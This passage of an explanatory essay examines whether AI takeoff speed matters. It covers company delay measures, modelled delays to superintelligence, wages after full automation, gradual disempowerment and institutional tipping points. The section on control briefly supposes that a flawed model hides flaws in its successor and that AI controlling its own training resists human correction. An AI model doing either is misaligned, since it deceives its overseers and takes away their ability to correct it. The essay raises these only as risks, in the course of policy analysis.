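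Anthropic also acted alone. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also paused model launches and promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent the day he announced the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

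OpenAI would rather limit how capable AI becomes. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*), and a week later, on 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea. They want AI companies to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to pass each one only after showing that they have enough safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They would measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

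OpenAI's plan could stretch a takeoff to almost any length, because a company might wait years at a threshold until it had the safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they didn't say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, nobody can estimate how many months the plan would add.

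### Turning two years into ten

Anthropic's measures and Amodei's waiting period are specific enough for their effects to be estimated. Lifland did this with the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (ASI). By comparison, stretching a two-year takeoff to ten years would require eight more years.

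| Measure | Estimated delay | Share of eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | 0.1% |
| 14-day wait | 4 weeks, to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 1% |
| 14-day wait | 37 days, to superintelligence | 1% |
| 60-day wait | 126 days, to superintelligence | 4% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months, to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4–5% |
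| The "year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain | 1 to 2 years | 13–25% |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate. The pretraining delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. A waiting period gains more because each model starts helping with research later, which in turn delays the next model. But researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

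Gaining eight years would need a very different kind of measure. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. If that ratio held for much longer waits, which is doubtful, companies would have to wait almost four years after every new model to delay superintelligence by eight years.

Davidson's guess about effective compute gives another way to estimate the requirement. If governments stopped all growth in AI computing power and prevented AI from speeding up research, but human researchers kept improving algorithms threefold a year, the 10,000-fold increase would still take only 8.4 years. The researchers would probably slow down without more computing power for experiments, so the two measures together might produce a takeoff of close to ten years.

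No single country could do this without losing its lead. If Chinese companies are a year behind, an eight-year American slowdown would be eight times as long as the US lead. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, the US would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind, while trying to slow China down. The group's proposal to hold off superintelligence until 2040 would also require more transparency from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios. Lifland prefers limits on companies' computing power for AI research to Amodei's capability thresholds, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle arguments about whether a model is safe.

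The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to about 50, but now thinks the offer is closer to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more sympathetic to the proposed law, but doubts Amodei's assumption that careful management and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

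Counting days of delay undervalues some of these measures. A waiting period lets evaluators examine each model before it helps to build its successor, which is useful even if it delays the end of the takeoff by only four months. It also gives companies practice, since a company that has never held back a model for 14 days is unlikely to hold one back for a year. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which could allow more safety work in the same amount of time. Still, even if everyone adopted Amodei's waiting period, a two-year takeoff would remain much closer to two years than to ten.

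### The cost of waiting

A slower takeoff also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. About 62 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, an eight-year delay would result in roughly 500 million more deaths, equal to about 6 percent of the people alive today.

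To benefit people alive today, that delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe enough to make up for the deaths. If the risk were 20 percent in a two-year takeoff, it would need to be below about 15 percent in a ten-year one. If it were only 5 percent in a two-year takeoff, even removing it wouldn't be enough. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces a 20 percent risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

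This calculation exaggerates the harm of waiting. AGI wouldn't end all deaths immediately, because new drugs would still need trials and factories. A ten-year takeoff would also bring many medical advances before it finished, since AI could do 60 percent of intellectual tasks by year five. But the calculation shows why someone who thinks the risk is small can reasonably oppose a long delay, even one meant to improve safety.

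Bostrom's working paper on the timing of superintelligence makes the strongest case for haste. It considers only people alive today, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people today have about 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would let them live about 1,400, then building it raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97 percent. This calculation assumes the alternative is never building superintelligence. When Bostrom allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time, he finds that some delay is often worthwhile.

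Counting future generations strengthens the case for a slower takeoff, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, whereas an eight-year delay would barely affect most of them. Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could then justify a ten-year takeoff. People who agree on every forecast can therefore disagree about how fast to go if they give future generations different weight.

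In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study the use of a risky technology rather than its development. In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many industries but might cause a disaster, and society learns over time how dangerous it is. Industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to give it up if the disaster happens. The best policy is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. Firms adopt it too quickly if they don't bear all the damage themselves.

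They find that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Waiting to adopt a better technology means giving up larger benefits, but a mistake with it also does more damage. Governments might therefore want to restrict the use of AI more in a two-year takeoff than in a ten-year one, even if they had no wish to protect workers.

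Adopting AI more slowly would keep it out of power grids and armies until people understood it better, without requiring anyone to stop research. But it couldn't prevent an accident inside an AI company, like the one at OpenAI in July.

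## What ends up the same at either speed

A ten-year takeoff gives people more time than a two-year one, but it might only delay the same result. By the end of either, AI can do the same things, and firms and governments have much the same reasons to use it. Wages, ownership and political influence might therefore end up the same.

### Wages when machines can do every job

Nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. If machines can do every job, that cost limits all wages, whether the machines took two years or ten to become that capable.

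*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) builds a model around this idea. It divides all work into tiny tasks that differ in complexity, meaning how much computing they need. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. People and machines are equally good at the tasks both can do. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another (the elasticity of substitution is 0.5). A single household supplies all the labour, owns all the capital and decides how much to save.

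In this model, automation raises wages by making the economy more productive and lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment in more machines helps workers as long as some tasks still need people. With the paper's starting values and no new investment, wages would fall to the machine level once machines could do 82 percent of all tasks. The model starts with 61 percent of tasks automated.

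| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

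Wages end at the same level in both AGI scenarios, about 64 percent below where they started. In both, the economy then grows by 18 percent a year and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Workers would still prefer the slower scenario because they would earn ordinary wages for longer.

Several factors could affect wages after a takeoff, and none depends directly on how long the takeoff lasts. Wages might hold up until robots can do the physical work as well. Korinek and Suh hold general productivity constant in these scenarios, but if it rose 2.8-fold, perhaps because AI automated research, the final wage would be back at its starting level. Wages could also keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. But scarce land or minerals could eventually bring wages down to the machine level, even under business as usual.

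The household in the model gains from full automation because it owns all the machines. Its total income rises 31 percent even before it builds more of them, while labour's share of that income falls from 66 to 18 percent. A real family that lives on wages and owns nothing would lose 64 percent of its income. Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that distribution is part of the system of production and ownership, not a correction to make afterwards. If so, incomes after full automation depend much more on who owns the machines than on how quickly the machines arrived.

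Speed can affect long-run wages if some tasks always need people. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that wages may then fall if automation outpaces investment. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and they collapse if the rate stays above 18 percent. If a takeoff leaves people with a tenth of the tasks they do today, the continuously compounded rate is 115 percent a year over two years and 23 percent over ten, so both takeoffs exceed the limit. A takeoff would have to last almost 13 years to stay below 18 percent. But the collapse is permanent only if automation continues at that pace. If it slows after the takeoff, wages recover, as in the bout-of-automation scenario.

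Job losses can also be sudden in a slower takeoff. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms combine people with AI. Firms that use both may replace their staff gradually. But if an industry is split between all-human and all-machine firms, the all-human firms can disappear suddenly when AI becomes slightly cheaper, even if AI improves smoothly.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also lose control of society in an orderly transition, without a coup or a rogue AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. American consumers account for about 70 percent of all spending in the economy, and workers receive about 60 percent of GDP. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and obey the law without constant coercion. This gave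 even the autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan a reason to educate their citizens, which helped both countries become democracies two generations later. A culture that badly harms its members also tends to die out with them.

If AI can do the work instead, institutions lose this reason to look after people. The deliberate ways people control institutions weaken too. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with AI, and a boycott achieves little if consumers have hardly any money. Where institutions already reward something harmful, such as addictive media, AI can supply it more effectively. Losing influence in one area also leads people to lose it in others. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing people can lobby for laws that make replacing people easier.

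In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but no longer decide much. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In the worse outcome, AI outbids people for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

Competitive pressure to rely on AI would exist in either takeoff. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, whether AI managers appeared last month or eight years ago. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the problem could begin before AI works independently, because people will probably compete first against teams of humans and AI. Those teams could win even if their work reflected human values less well. Making AI obedient might not be enough to prevent this. In *AI #197*,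 Mowshowitz (2026) expects strong pressure to hand the future over to AI even if somebody builds a superintelligence with the right aims, and thinks all the known alternatives look even worse.

Some parts of the argument depend on speed, though. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will develop faster than regulators can adapt, and that people won't have time to build up cultural "antibodies" against convincing fakes or manipulative companions. People have only slowly learned to deal with spam and addictive social media. A ten-year takeoff would help with both problems, but perhaps not enough.

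*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism is fair, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote for a while, and they can block data centres or elect governments that restrict AI. A ten-year takeoff would give them more opportunities to do so. The points of human oversight that Narayanan favours would also help people keep control, but somebody would have to enforce them despite competitive pressure.

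### Noah Smith on the intelligence explosion

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), published on 20 November, the economics writer Noah Smith is increasingly sceptical that discussions of AI safety focus on the right question. Almost all the discussions he comes across are about whether AI will soon improve itself explosively and whether companies should slow down to prevent that.

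The essay summarises the arguments on both sides. In September, Ramez Naam wrote that AI could automate only short pieces of AI research, that each improvement would speed up research by less than the last, and that continued acceleration would need exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign that progress was speeding up. In November, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accepted that progress had sped up, but found that each unit of it was costing more, and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

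On the other side, Smith cites METR's report on Anthropic and an argument by Dwarkesh Patel. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics because AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects a similar leap in AI research.

METR's findings superseded Naam's point about acceleration but are compatible with Garicano and Imas's. Progress can speed up while each step gets more expensive, as long as companies keep spending more. So the evidence doesn't settle how explosive progress will be, which is a problem for any policy that works only at one speed.

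Pacing AI development is also hardest when progress is explosive. In the earlier example of a thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the final tenfold gain took about six weeks with a strong feedback loop (E = 1.5) and 3.7 years with a weaker one (E = 0.9). A regulator that needed three months to confirm that a company had passed the hundredfold mark would be too late in the explosive case but have plenty of time in the slower one. Pacing would then work best when progress was slow and people needed it least. But this is mainly a reason to agree on limits early. A limit that took effect at a tenfold gain would leave about six months in the explosive case, which is short but might still be enough.

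Two days after Smith's essay, Williams argued that even the best sceptical arguments show only that believers in superintelligence are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. Sceptics therefore can't dismiss the problems AI might bring just because they expect them later. But agreement on direction doesn't show that speed is unimportant, because change in the same direction might lead to different endpoints at different speeds.

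### When the speed changes the endpoint

The argument that takeoff speed doesn't matter fails if there is path dependence, meaning that society could settle into either of two lasting endpoints after AGI and a faster takeoff makes the worse one more likely. Similarly, someone who drinks a bottle of whisky over a month can recover between small doses, but drinking it all in an hour can kill them.

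A minimal model works the same way. An institution's health is 100 when it works well and 0 when it has collapsed. Above 50, it closes its remaining gap to 100 at a rate of 1/a per year, where a is its adjustment time in years. Below 50, it declines to 0 by itself, because people stop relying on it. A takeoff does S points of damage, spread evenly over T years. The damage the institution hasn't repaired when the takeoff ends, D, is S multiplied by the share not yet absorbed in the adjustment model from the beginning:

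D = S × (a/T) × (1 − e^(−T/a))

If D exceeds 50, the institution collapses. Otherwise it makes a full recovery.

Suppose the total damage is 80 points and the adjustment time is five years. The unrepaired damage reaches 35 points in the ten-year takeoff, and the institution recovers. In the two-year takeoff it would reach 66, so the institution falls below 50 on the way and never recovers.

| Total damage | A two-year takeoff causes collapse if adjustment takes more than | A ten-year takeoff causes collapse if adjustment takes more than |
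|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 5.3 years | 27 years |
| 80 points | 1.9 years | 9.7 years |
| 100 points | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |

With 80 points of total damage, the length of the takeoff only matters for institutions that need between about two and ten years to adjust. Institutions that adjust faster than that survive either takeoff, and slower ones don't survive at either speed. If the total damage is below 50 points, every institution survives both takeoffs.

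The model assumes that the damage stops when the takeoff ends. Kulveit and colleagues describe more persistent damage, because AI would still be cheaper than people afterwards. If AI kept doing 12 points of damage a year, an institution with a five-year adjustment time would head towards 60 points and collapse after either takeoff. A slower takeoff wouldn't prevent this by itself, but it could give people time to do so, for example by passing laws that permanently reduce the pressure.

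### Wealth, constitutions and control of AI

AI wealth could plausibly settle into either broad or concentrated ownership. If most people have a share, through investments or taxes, they also have the money and votes to defend it, whereas a few people who own nearly everything can pay for lobbying to keep it. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, compares concentrated ownership to states that live off oil and have little reason to serve their citizens. It concludes that governments must pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to.

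Norway shows that the order of events can matter. It was already a stable democracy when it found a large oil field in 1969. It introduced a special tax on oil profits in 1975 and created a public oil fund in 1990. If a government moved at that pace from the start of an AI takeoff, the tax would come four years after the end of a two-year takeoff but four years before the end of a ten-year one. The fund would come after either had ended. A government could still redistribute AI wealth later, but it might have to overcome much richer opponents.

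Constitutions depend partly on expectations, because officials obey a court order more readily if they expect other officials to obey it too. If enough of them stop expecting that, the courts lose their power. A country can usually survive one emergency measure of doubtful legality if a court rules on it before the next. In the model, with a repair time of three years (about the length of a US federal lawsuit that goes to trial), 80 points of damage would cause collapse in a two-year takeoff but leave only 23 points unrepaired after a ten-year one. Courts can issue urgent orders within days, however, and if they did so consistently and governments complied, a constitution might survive either takeoff.

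People could either keep or lose control over AI systems, because companies use each generation of AI to help check the next. A sound model helps researchers find flaws in its successor, but a flawed model might hide them. If researchers need six months to understand and fix a failure, 80 points of damage spread evenly over the takeoff would leave only 20 points unrepaired in the two-year case and 4 in the ten-year case. But the danger probably grows towards the end. If all the damage came in the last quarter of the takeoff, 51 points would be unrepaired in the two-year case, barely enough for people to lose control, and 16 in the ten-year case.

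All these damage figures are invented, and nobody knows where the real tipping points are. But mistakes in controlling AI are likely to have the longest-lasting consequences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls a loss of human influence permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain it. Countries have broken up great fortunes and restored democracy after dictatorships, but AI that controlled its own training and security could stop people from ever correcting it. The risk of losing control is therefore a better reason to care about how long a takeoff lasts than the effect on wages after full automation.

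### Both shorter than a generation

Another argument that the speed matters little is that both takeoffs are shorter than a generation. Children born at the start of a ten-year takeoff would still be in primary school at the end, and most voters, judges and managers would have formed their habits before it began. If society adapts to AI mainly as one generation replaces another, neither takeoff allows much adaptation.

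The adjustment model supports this argument for changes that take 30 years to absorb, where the two takeoffs differ by only 12 percentage points. The gap is largest, at 44 points, when adjustment takes around two and a half years, and it falls below 10 points only when adjustment takes longer than about 36 years or less than about three months. The argument therefore works for deeply held values and the makeup of the workforce, but not for most laws, court cases or company reorganisations.

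Even a small gap can matter near a tipping point. With 60 points of damage, an institution that needs 25 years to adjust would barely survive a ten-year takeoff and would collapse in a two-year one. Slow adjustments can also depend on faster ones. A society might need a generation to learn how to live with AI companions, but a legislature could restrict their sale to children within a few years. The eight extra years would be too short for the learning but long enough to pass a law that protects children in the meantime.
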